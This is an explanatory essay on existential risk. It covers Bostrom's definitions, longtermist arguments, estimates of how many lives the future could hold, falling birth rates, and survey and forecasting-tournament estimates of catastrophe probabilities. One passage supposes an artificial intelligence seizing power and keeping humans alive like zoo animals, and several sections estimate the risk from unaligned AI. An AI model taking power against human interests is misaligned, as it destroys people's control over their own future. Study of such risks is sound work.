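# Long-run trajectories of humanity and the case for prioritising existential risk

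## What an existential risk is and what the argument about it claims

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out early or permanently lose most of what its future could have held. Some philosophers think that reducing such risks should come before almost every other attempt to do good. A still common introduction to their reasoning is Derek Parfit's comparison, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone.

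He took each outcome to be worse than the one before it and asked which difference was greater. He supposed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, a guess psychologists have since tested in surveys. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater". The step from peace to 99% kills 99 times as many people as the step from there to 100%, so he would be badly wrong if only deaths counted. His reason was the length of time at stake. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If a billion years were a day, ten thousand years would be less than a second. If 1% of people survived, humanity could still have the rest of that billion years.

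Parfit expected two groups to agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would count the future happiness that would be lost. People who care little about total happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world community would say that the highest achievements of these kinds still lie ahead. So Parfit's comparison doesn't depend on adding up future lives, although the best-known later calculations do.

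Nuclear weapons had been the main source of such worries since 1945. Before the first atomic test, Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the American bomb project, ordered a study of whether the explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. That was impossible, but the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because the people running it could not be sure beforehand. The American and Soviet arsenals then posed a much larger one. By the 1990s a few authors, among them the philosopher John Leslie, were studying human extinction as a subject, whatever its cause. Bostrom widened the subject further by putting permanent losses that leave people alive in the same category as extinction. He also ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology above nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction.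 Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, an interview with a researcher at Cambridge's centre for the subject, covers how Parfit's writing helped motivate the modern movement.

### Bostrom's definition

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the definition that later writers often start from. On this definition, a risk is existential if it could bring all intelligent life that began on Earth to a premature end, or could drastically and permanently destroy that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. If either happens, it is called an existential catastrophe.

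He classifies risks on a grid by scope and severity. Scope is how many people a disaster would affect, from a single person, through a region or group, to the whole world, then many generations, and finally all or almost all future generations, which he calls "pan-generational". Severity can be "imperceptible", "endurable" or "crushing", where a crushing harm kills people or ruins their quality of life for good. In the simpler 2002 grid, a stolen car was personal and endurable, a fatal car crash personal and terminal, and a genocide local and terminal. In the later grid, existential risks are those that are both pan-generational and crushing. The classification doesn't depend on probability, so a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening still counts as an existential risk if it would be bad enough. Whether anyone should spend money on it is a separate question.

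Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, which means productive capacity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In the table, "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life of any species.

| Class | What happens | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity ends before it reaches technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
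| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks further technical change |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right | Machines without consciousness replace biological intelligence |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | A hostile alien civilisation destroys a thriving human one |

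Bostrom thinks people today can ignore subsequent ruination in practice, because they can influence it only by helping humanity reach maturity in good condition. But an estimate of what humanity gains by surviving this century still has to allow for the chance that things go wrong much later.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe can happen without extinction, even with billions of people still alive. One example would be a totalitarian world government that nobody ever manages to remove. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article about what people who care about the long run should work on, describes a stranger example, in which an artificial intelligence takes power, creates a future with almost no value in it, and keeps *Homo sapiens* going much as people now keep giant pandas.

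Human extinction is also not sufficient for an existential catastrophe. The universe will eventually become unable to support life, and if humanity has by then achieved a good part of what it could, Bostrom would call its history an existential success. He also sees no catastrophe as such if the biological species disappears because its descendants have changed too much to belong to it. But by his definition, the *premature* extinction of all intelligent life that began on Earth is an existential catastrophe.

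The war that kills 99% of people shows why the wider category is useful. Parfit's ranking makes sense only if the surviving 1% recover. If they instead remain a small population living at subsistence level until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, the lesser war destroys nearly as much of the future as the greater one, and a person worried about the next billion years should fear both. Bostrom thinks survivors would probably rebuild, and asks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse to explain what would stop them. Whether they would rebuild is an empirical question that the definition of existential risk doesn't settle.

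Other disputes are about values. An observer could in principle find out whether humanity has died out, or has stopped short of technological maturity, without making moral judgments. But calling a future a flawed realization, or saying that good prospects have gone to ruin, requires a view about what makes a future good. Bostrom accepts that the concept of existential risk is therefore partly evaluative. Two people could agree about every fact of a world full of contented machines and disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. Bostrom concludes, oddly but reasonably, that if a perfectly reliable genie offered humanity any future it liked, and everybody agreed on one, humanity would still face the existential risk of choosing badly.

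The same difficulty applies to extinction. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that if it were better not to exist, collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. By 2013 he counted all premature extinction and left the question of how bad it is to separate argument. The later version is easier to use, because people who disagree about the value of human survival can still talk about the same event.

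*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes a different objection, that the 2002 definition sets the bar needlessly high and treats disasters of mass suffering that humanity survives as less important. Bostrom had said in the essay that an "endurable" risk may still be very serious and quite unacceptable, which is enough to answer an objection about terminology. But he also ranked the world wars and the great epidemics by calling them "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, and a definition can't justify that ranking.

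### Expected value, axiology and two ways of stating a risk

The ranking comes from calculating expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme will certainly save 500 lives, and another has one chance in a thousand of saving a million. The second has an expected value of 1,000 lives, twice that of the first, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. By the same calculation, a small reduction in the probability of a very large loss can outweigh a certain and visible benefit.

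Expected value also helps with a problem in defining existential catastrophe. If an existential catastrophe is an event that *in fact* destroys most of the future's value, people living under a seemingly permanent world dictatorship could not be certain that one had happened, since the regime might fall after two hundred years. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that helping someone across a road might also count, if it led to a tyranny a century later through an unforeseeable chain of meetings and births. She leans towards defining existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, given the evidence. In *The Precipice*, as cited in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord instead defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves suspects that the two definitions are equivalent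 on the best reading of "potential".

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and an expected value calculation needs one to assign values to outcomes. An axiology alone does not settle what people should do, because duties or rights may forbid bringing about the best outcome. This literature relies mostly on the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it, no matter who has it or when. A happy life in the year 5000 therefore adds as much value as an equally happy life now, and preventing that life from ever starting loses all of that value. Greaves notes that extinction is much less clearly bad on views where only effects on particular people matter, or where relieving suffering has strong priority over happiness.

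Period risk is the chance of catastrophe within one stretch of time, such as a century, while cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over a whole span. If the period risk is 1% per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is 0.99^100, or about 36.6%, so the cumulative risk is about 63.4%. Halving the risk in the first century alone lowers the cumulative risk only to about 63.2%. The same project can therefore look impressive when judged by period risk and negligible when judged by cumulative risk. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad (2023) argues that focusing on cumulative risk is one of the errors that inflate the estimated value of reducing risk.

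The sum also assumes that the risk is the same in every century. That may be reasonable for asteroids, where longer exposure means more danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism* contrasts such hazards with transition risks, which arise during a change from one condition to another, and a constant rate would give the wrong answer for these.

### Three separate claims

People who say that existential risk should be a priority may mean any of three things. The most modest is that **existential risk matters a great deal**. Even someone who gives no weight to unborn people can accept this, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths. Bostrom lists other reasons to accept it that don't depend on the total view, such as a duty to hand on what earlier generations built, and the philosopher Robert Adams's idea of loyalty to the human future as a shared project.

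**Strong longtermism** is a claim about when the important effects of an action occur. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a version of it in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near. The far future starts, say, a hundred years from now. Benefits are the gains a person could estimate when deciding, compared with a baseline such as wasting the money. Greaves and MacAskill also defend a parallel claim about what people ought to do.

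Greaves and MacAskill restrict their claim to important decisions. They have in mind a society or philanthropist with money to spend on any cause, and a person choosing a career. They leave open whether the claim holds for other decisions. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that the standard case covers only a small set of risks and choices, while many longtermists are drawn to the much broader view that far-future effects settle nearly every choice. This broader view needs evidence beyond what supports the narrow one.

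The final claim is that **reducing existential risk is the best way to act on strong longtermism**. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, comes close to this claim. The claim needs a further premise, that nothing else people can do now would improve the far future by a comparable amount. *Beyond Existential Risk*, written by longtermists, argues against that premise on the grounds that people alive today may also influence which values and institutions become permanent in a civilisation that survives.

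An objection to one of these claims may not refute the others. If nobody can foresee effects more than a century ahead, strong longtermism fails, but the 80 million expected deaths are still a reason to guard against extinction. If existential risk were tiny and very hard to reduce, the case for working on it would be weaker, but a strong longtermist could focus on values and institutions instead.

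## The courses civilization could take and how many lives they could hold

How much an existential catastrophe would destroy depends on what would have happened without it. *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) defines a long-run trajectory as the path civilisation takes over the entire future period in which it could exist, and sorts these trajectories into four types. On a *status quo* trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is. On a *catastrophe* trajectory, one or more events seriously harm it. On a *technological transformation* trajectory, radical inventions fundamentally change its course, and on an *astronomical* trajectory, it expands beyond the Earth. One type can lead to another. For example, people might need new technology before they could settle other planets, and a disaster could strike at any stage.

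Baum and colleagues say that some current actions may affect which course civilisation takes. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank Baum led, went further when it announced their paper, saying that whether humanity meets with catastrophe or something better depends on what people do today.

### Why the present situation is unlikely to last

Baum and colleagues think a status quo trajectory is unlikely to persist, especially because of slow astronomical changes. For example, the Sun is growing brighter and will make the Earth uninhabitable in perhaps a billion years, so a civilisation that never leaves Earth will end by then.

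In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives reasons to expect change much sooner. A permanent status quo would mean that humanity had just reached its final condition, at the end of the fastest period of change in recorded history. He calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100. Such growth can't continue forever either, since an economy that doubles every 20 years, roughly the modern rate, would multiply by about 10^30 in two thousand years. Growth must either stop or lead to a very different condition for humanity.

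Bostrom has his own four families of scenario: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. The plateau is closest to a status quo trajectory, though it also covers futures in which technology advances some way past today's level and then stops for good. Bostrom finds no convincing reason why it would stop. Known physics doesn't seem to forbid further progress. Some machines may be too complex to build by trial and error, but that barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence all at once. People might also decide to stop, but their decision would have to bind every country and every secret laboratory for tens of thousands of years, and the surveillance or mind control used to enforce it might itself change human life beyond recognition. A decision to stop still looks like the most credible of these explanations, and Bostrom allows that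 a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance could keep everything as it was for a long time, which would be a case of lock-in.

Humanity could also move beyond the plateau to what Bostrom calls the posthuman condition, meaning any radical change in human circumstances, such as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years. People wouldn't have to alter their biology to reach it. This family corresponds to technological transformation in the other scheme. One invention that could bring it about is uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of the mind on a computer. The change could be gradual or very fast. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom points out that this follows only if intelligence grows faster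 than the difficulty of the next improvement. A posthuman civilisation could still die out or fall back, but he thinks the yearly chance of either may decline once it has survived the dangerous inventions and settled other worlds.

A civilisation spread over many star systems would almost certainly count as posthuman in Bostrom's scheme, which has no separate category for an astronomical trajectory. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that such a civilisation might last because independent settlements around many stars would make it hard for any one disaster to kill everyone, and the civilisation could outlive individual settlements. This trajectory may end with the death of the stars, over trillions of years. Ord also raises the possibility that the settlers' values drift so far that nobody would say the original civilisation had survived.

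### Whether a collapsed civilisation would recover

Baum and colleagues class both extinction and recurrent collapse as catastrophes, but the two outcomes are very different if survivors can rebuild. Bostrom expects that they would, but he lists some things that could stop them. The disaster might destroy a resource that recovery depends on, the human gene pool might degenerate beyond repair, or someone might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down a civilisation, which nobody could then erase from human knowledge.

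History gives only limited reassurance that civilization would recover from a global collapse. As Bostrom himself says, every collapse on record was local, and other advanced societies carried on. Survivors of a global collapse would have no such societies to trade with or learn from. The case for recovery therefore rests mostly on the time available. Farming began about ten thousand years ago. If the second climb from farming to industry took a hundred times as long as the first, it would still use only a thousandth of the billion years the Earth may have left. This is a good answer to the objection that recovery would be slow, but it doesn't help if the obstacle is permanent.

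Civilisation might also collapse and recover repeatedly. Bostrom thinks this would need an unusual cause, one strong enough to bring down global civilisation but too weak to kill everyone. The cause would also have to return each time, however much the civilisations differed and however hard each tried to learn from the last. If each cycle has a 1% chance of being the final one, because people either escape the pattern or die out, the chance that the pattern survives 500 cycles is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The cycle could go on indefinitely only if the chance of its ending kept shrinking fast enough.

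Bostrom applies the same reasoning to plateaus. The longer the period, the less likely technology is to stay between the minimum people need to survive and the maximum they could achieve. This makes extinction and technological maturity both more likely in the long run, but it isn't a reason to expect one rather than the other.

### From 10^16 lives to 10^52

Bostrom's smallest estimate of how many lives the future could hold assumes that nobody leaves the Earth. If the planet can sustain a billion people, an eighth of today's population, for another billion years, there will be 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 years of human life. At 100 years per life, that is 10^16 lives. About 100 billion people have lived so far (Newberry 2021, *How many lives does the future hold?*), so this future would contain 100,000 times as many lives as the past.

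For biological humans in space, Bostrom begins with the part of the universe that people could ever reach. His figures for its size and the matter in it imply roughly 3 × 10^19 stars. He then assumes that:

- one star in a thousand has a habitable planet, which gives 3 × 10^16 planets;
- each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, or 10^18 years of life, as on Earth.

Multiplying these gives about 3 × 10^34 years of human life, which Bostrom rounds to 10^34, or 10^32 lives of 100 years. He admits that the numbers of stars, planets and settlers are debatable, but the total would still be astronomical if it were a thousand times smaller.

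The largest estimate replaces people on planets with minds running on computers. Here he assumes that:

- advanced computers powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second;
- a human brain performs 10^17 operations a second, so each star could run 10^25 minds at normal speed;
- stars last five billion years on average, which gives 5 × 10^34 years of experience per star.

The total over 3 × 10^19 stars is about 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives. Bostrom also gives the total as 10^71 basic operations, which looks like a mistake, since 10^54 years at 10^17 operations a second is about 3 × 10^78. He calls 10^52 a lower bound because a civilisation with technology not yet imagined might come close to the limits of known physics and run far more minds. The bound holds only if people can build such computers and copy minds onto them, and the lives matter only if the copies are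 conscious.

Thorstad collects calculations of the same form by other longtermists. The table lists Bostrom's three estimates alongside three by Greaves and MacAskill (two for places beyond the Earth and one for the Earth) and one by MacAskill alone for an Earth with ten billion people.

| Where people live | Alive at once | For how long | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10 billion | 1 million years | 10^14 |
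| Earth | 1 billion | 1 billion years | 10^16 |
| Earth | 10 billion | 500 million years | 5 × 10^16 |
| Solar System | 10^19 | 10 billion years | 10^27 |
| Reachable universe, biological | about 10^25 | 1 billion years | 10^32 |
| Milky Way | 10^25 | 10 trillion years | 10^36 |
| Reachable universe, on computers | about 10^44 | 5 billion years | 10^52 |

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for the Milky Way alone is ten thousand times larger than Bostrom's biological estimate for the entire reachable universe. They assume that the Milky Way holds about as many people as Bostrom assumes for billions of galaxies, and that this population lasts ten trillion years rather than his one billion. The assumptions about crowding and duration matter more than the amount of space.

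These totals describe what could happen if all went well. Newberry estimates the *expected* number of future lives at about 10^30, most of them digital, and at about 10^28 on very pessimistic assumptions about expansion into space. The largest possible futures dominate the expectation, so it can stay high even if they are very unlikely. A one-in-ten-billion chance of a future with 10^40 lives adds 10^30 to the average by itself. A reader can therefore accept the estimate and still think the future will almost certainly hold far fewer lives.

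### The physical limits

In the standard cosmological model, the expansion of space is accelerating, so most distant galaxies are receding too fast for anything sent from Earth to reach them. Ord calculates that a signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. He calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. It holds about 20 billion galaxies (less than 5% of those in the observable universe) and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. With that many stars, Bostrom's biological and digital totals would rise by a factor of between 30 and 3,000.

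A spacecraft that averages a tenth of light speed can reach only a tenth as far as light, and since volume grows with the cube of distance, it has access to only a thousandth of the matter. It would also have to speed up repeatedly, because the expansion of space slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. Journeys between groups of galaxies take millions of years, and Ord thinks they would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. This counts against the biological estimate more than the digital one.

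The affectable universe is slowly shrinking. Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, a loss of one part in five billion. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the total, and a billion years about 20%. In about 150 billion years, people here could reach only the 55 or so galaxies that gravity binds to the Milky Way, and those galaxies will have begun to merge.

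Matter and energy are harder to bound. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or thin gas between the galaxies. But stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can give off 5.7% of its mass as light. A civilisation that mastered this could have far more energy than Bostrom's star-powered computers would. It could also get more computation from its energy by waiting, because the universe is cooling and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature. By Ord's figures, the same energy would allow a trillion times as much computation 500 billion years from now. He treats this as an upper bound, because hardware might never work at such temperatures, and notes that other researchers have disputed the advantage of waiting.

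Even then the total is finite. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argue that no civilisation made of matter could live forever in any kind of universe. Bostrom takes from their work a limit of about 10^121 irreversible computations, assuming that all reachable mass and energy went into computing once the universe had stopped cooling. Ord's distances also depend on the standard model of cosmology, and he warns that he would have to redo the analysis if the expansion of the universe turned out not to be accelerating.

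### Falling birth rates

These figures measure how many lives could be supported. Thorstad objects that nobody has shown that populations will grow that large. For most of history populations did grow as large as their resources allowed, since parents wanted more children than they could feed and numbers rose whenever food supplies did. This is no longer true of industrial societies, which could support many more people than they have. Women have fewer children on average as education, paid work and expectations about family life change. The world average fell from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3 in the United Nations figures for 2022. The same year's figures were 1.8 for the United States, 1.3 for Italy and 1.1 for South Korea.

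Most demographers expect world population to peak by 2100, at no more than 11 or 12 billion, and then to shrink. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whose work Thorstad relies on, found that if fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman and stayed there, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

A simplified version of the calculation shows why the number is so small. A population replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman, slightly more than two because some girls die before they can have children and a little over half of babies are boys. At 1.66 children per woman, each generation is 1.66/2.1, or 79%, of the size of the one before. Suppose a generation lasts 30 years and the population starts at 10 billion.

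| Years after the peak | Population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion |
| 90 | 4.9 billion |
| 300 | 950 million |
| 600 | 90 million |
| 900 | 8.5 million |

If each generation is 79% as large as the last, the population falls below one billion, the figure Bostrom called conservative, in less than three centuries. About 4 billion babies are now born every 30 years, so total births from now on would be 4 billion divided by 0.21, or about 19 billion. Raising fertility to 1.8 increases that total only to 28 billion, so in either case most of the people who will ever live have already died.

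The result depends heavily on fertility staying low forever. If the decline lasted 600 years and births then returned to the replacement rate, the remaining 90 million people could hold steady for a billion years and produce 9 × 10^14 further lives, about a tenth of Bostrom's 10^16. A temporary fall in population, even a drastic one, hardly matters on this timescale, while a permanent fall eliminates almost all future lives. Bostrom's question about plateaus also applies here. Fertility more than halved within a single lifetime, so anyone who expects it to stay at 1.66 for the next thousand years should explain what would keep it there. The assumption that a population could stay at exactly the replacement rate for a billion years needs explaining too.

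Population could recover through selection. Some religious and cultural groups have many more children than average, and if their children do the same, these groups will make up a growing share of the population until the total rises again. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly in these groups too, that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size, and that the process would take many centuries, during which the groups could change. This is a strong objection to a forecast for 2200 but a weaker one to a forecast for all time, because a few centuries are short compared with a billion years and a recovery needs only one group, at some point, to keep having many children.

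Thorstad reports that existing government policies to raise birth rates show few signs of reversing the decline and have often had undesirable side effects. He is equally doubtful that technology will reverse it. People had fewer children even as washing machines and disposable nappies made raising them easier, fertility treatments became common and working hours in many countries nearly halved. These are good reasons not to count on a rebound soon, though they come from a short and unusual period of history.

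Demographic habits could also slow expansion into space. Thorstad considers a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which settlers advance at a tenth of the speed of light, and argues that real settlers would have no reason to move on until their new planet was crowded. If that takes a thousand years and the next star is five light years away, the frontier advances at half a percent of light speed. By Ord's cube rule, such a civilisation could reach about 2,500 of the 20 billion galaxies. This figure is very rough because at low speeds it depends on where the nearest galaxies are, but 2,500 galaxies could still hold far more people than the Earth.

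Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his demographic argument. He regards their possibility, likelihood and value as open questions, and thinks their numbers might follow different rules. Bostrom's discussion of uploading suggests that copying a mind might take minutes or hours, so the population would grow as fast as people could build hardware to run it. Birth rates therefore matter a great deal to the estimate of 10^16 lives on Earth, but very little to the estimate of 10^52 or to Newberry's 10^30. Anyone who doubts that software could have a life worth counting is left with the biological estimates, all of which require people to keep having enough children for millions of years.

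## How likely an existential catastrophe is thought to be

The case for protecting humanity's future depends on how likely humanity is to lose it, as well as on how large it could be. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no past rate from which to calculate the risk. For natural hazards, the risk can instead be estimated from the survival of *Homo sapiens* through at least 200,000 years of asteroids, volcanoes and disease. The record for human-made dangers is very short, and nearly every published estimate of their risk is a judgement.

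### Natural hazards and the survival record

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's long survival to set a limit on the natural risk of extinction. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate, μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−14.3), or less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be 10%, so a rate above that is unlikely but possible. The limit is tighter if the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, because the chance of surviving that long falls to 10% at a rate of only 1 in 870,000 a year.

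Over a century, these three rates come to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%. They are upper bounds, and the true risk could be far lower. They improve on a list of known hazards because they also cover natural dangers nobody has discovered.

A long record of survival may be misleading, because only a surviving species can examine its own record. If scientists take a very long time to appear, any scientist who looks back will find a long history of survival, even if most species like ours go extinct early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by adding a further step, "observerhood", at which a species becomes able to study how long it has lasted.

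In their simplest model, observerhood is equally likely to arrive in any year. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and observerhood after a million, very few species would reach observerhood, and those that did would mostly do so early, after about 1,000 years on average. Their scientists would therefore find a short record, so a record of 200,000 years is still good evidence against a high extinction rate. However slowly observerhood tends to arrive in this model, the strictest ceiling rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the 10% ceiling from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

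This answer fails if observers always take the same time to appear. If they always take 195,000 years, every observer will find a record at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years of ours are evidence about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million (they give 1 in 200 million). They argue that anyone who accepts that we could have been so lucky has no good reason to rule out science coming unusually early. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but this behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. That is decent evidence that the timing could vary, though it concerns art and tools, and science came late everywhere.

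Other evidence, which doesn't depend on humans having survived, is consistent with the same upper limits. The highest estimate of the typical extinction rate for mammals is about 1 in 560,000 per species per year. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once in six million years. Volcanoes fit the limits less easily, because by one estimate very large eruptions happen every 17,000 years. At that rate, most of them can't be deadly enough to wipe out humanity. The worst eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, was 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after it.

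This applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. A new disease that once would have killed a few isolated bands of people can now spread by plane. The ceilings still limit what people can reasonably believe about natural diseases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that anyone who thinks such a disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe modern conditions have multiplied the danger at least 14 times, or 870 times on the tightest ceiling.

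### Man-made dangers and the first estimates

The same method is almost useless for nuclear weapons, because the record since 1945 is compatible with almost any estimate of the danger. Humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving those 81 years even if the yearly risk of extinction had been 2.8%. At that rate, the chance of extinction within a century would be about 94%.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues still think the man-made risks are probably greater than the natural ones. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, his lower figure implies a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, over four times the loosest upper bound on natural extinction risk. Both the one in three and the one in a thousand are guesses, and 1962 was not a typical year. But the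 calculation shows that nuclear war could pose a greater extinction risk than all natural hazards combined, even if very few such wars would kill everyone.

With no useful record, researchers have mostly asked people what they think. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire handed out at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously, because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and expected several cognitive biases to have affected the rest. The respondents were also self-selected, since they had chosen to attend the conference. They rated superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology as the most likely causes of extinction, at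 5% each. Nanotechnology was not among the main risk categories in the large forecasting tournament of 2022, which suggests that such lists partly reflect the concerns of their time.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave his own considered estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe over roughly the next hundred years, which was one in six. He put the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, at one in ten, engineered pandemics at about one in thirty, climate change at one in a thousand, and an asteroid or comet at one in a million. He assigned most of the remaining risk to man-made dangers that fit none of his categories or that nobody has foreseen. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that the figures are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, he thought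 that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, with mixed news on pandemics and AI.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to improve on surveys and individual judgement. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about politics and economics, usually no more than two years ahead. From June to October 2022, the participants forecast dozens of questions, first alone and then in teams, and wrote down their reasons. The organisers paid prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

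Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon enough to pay the winners, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. For questions that ran past 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say and earn more the closer they come. The hope is that people who predict others' answers well also predict events well. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says there is some evidence for this over short periods but little over long ones.

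The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

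| Cause | Oxford conference, 2008: extinction by 2100 | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe in about a century | Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| All causes | 19% | 16.7% | 1% |

Part of the difference between Ord and the superforecasters comes from their definitions. A permanent dictatorship, or an AI that took power and kept some humans alive, would count as an existential catastrophe for Ord but not as extinction in the tournament. The definitions can hardly explain the whole gap on engineered pandemics, where his figure is 330 times theirs. Ord also thinks an engineered pandemic is about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is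 about seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction.

The experts and superforecasters were paid to argue for four months, but their views barely converged. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. They think it makes more sense if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, especially about events too distant for anyone to prove them wrong soon. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

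Some of the failure may have been practical. In comments under the institute's announcement, participants described hastily written notes and waits of a week or more for a response, and one commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But the gap was also very wide at the start of a smaller project, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

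The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that now have answers. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts had given it 8.6%. This is not a strong reason to trust the experts more on AI risk, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and individual accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. On average, participants were also less accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

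### Estimates from 2026

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, again meaning one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The answers depended on how fast AI would improve by 2030. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert gives a 1% chance by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the figures are 5% and 10%. In the rapid scenario, the estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%.

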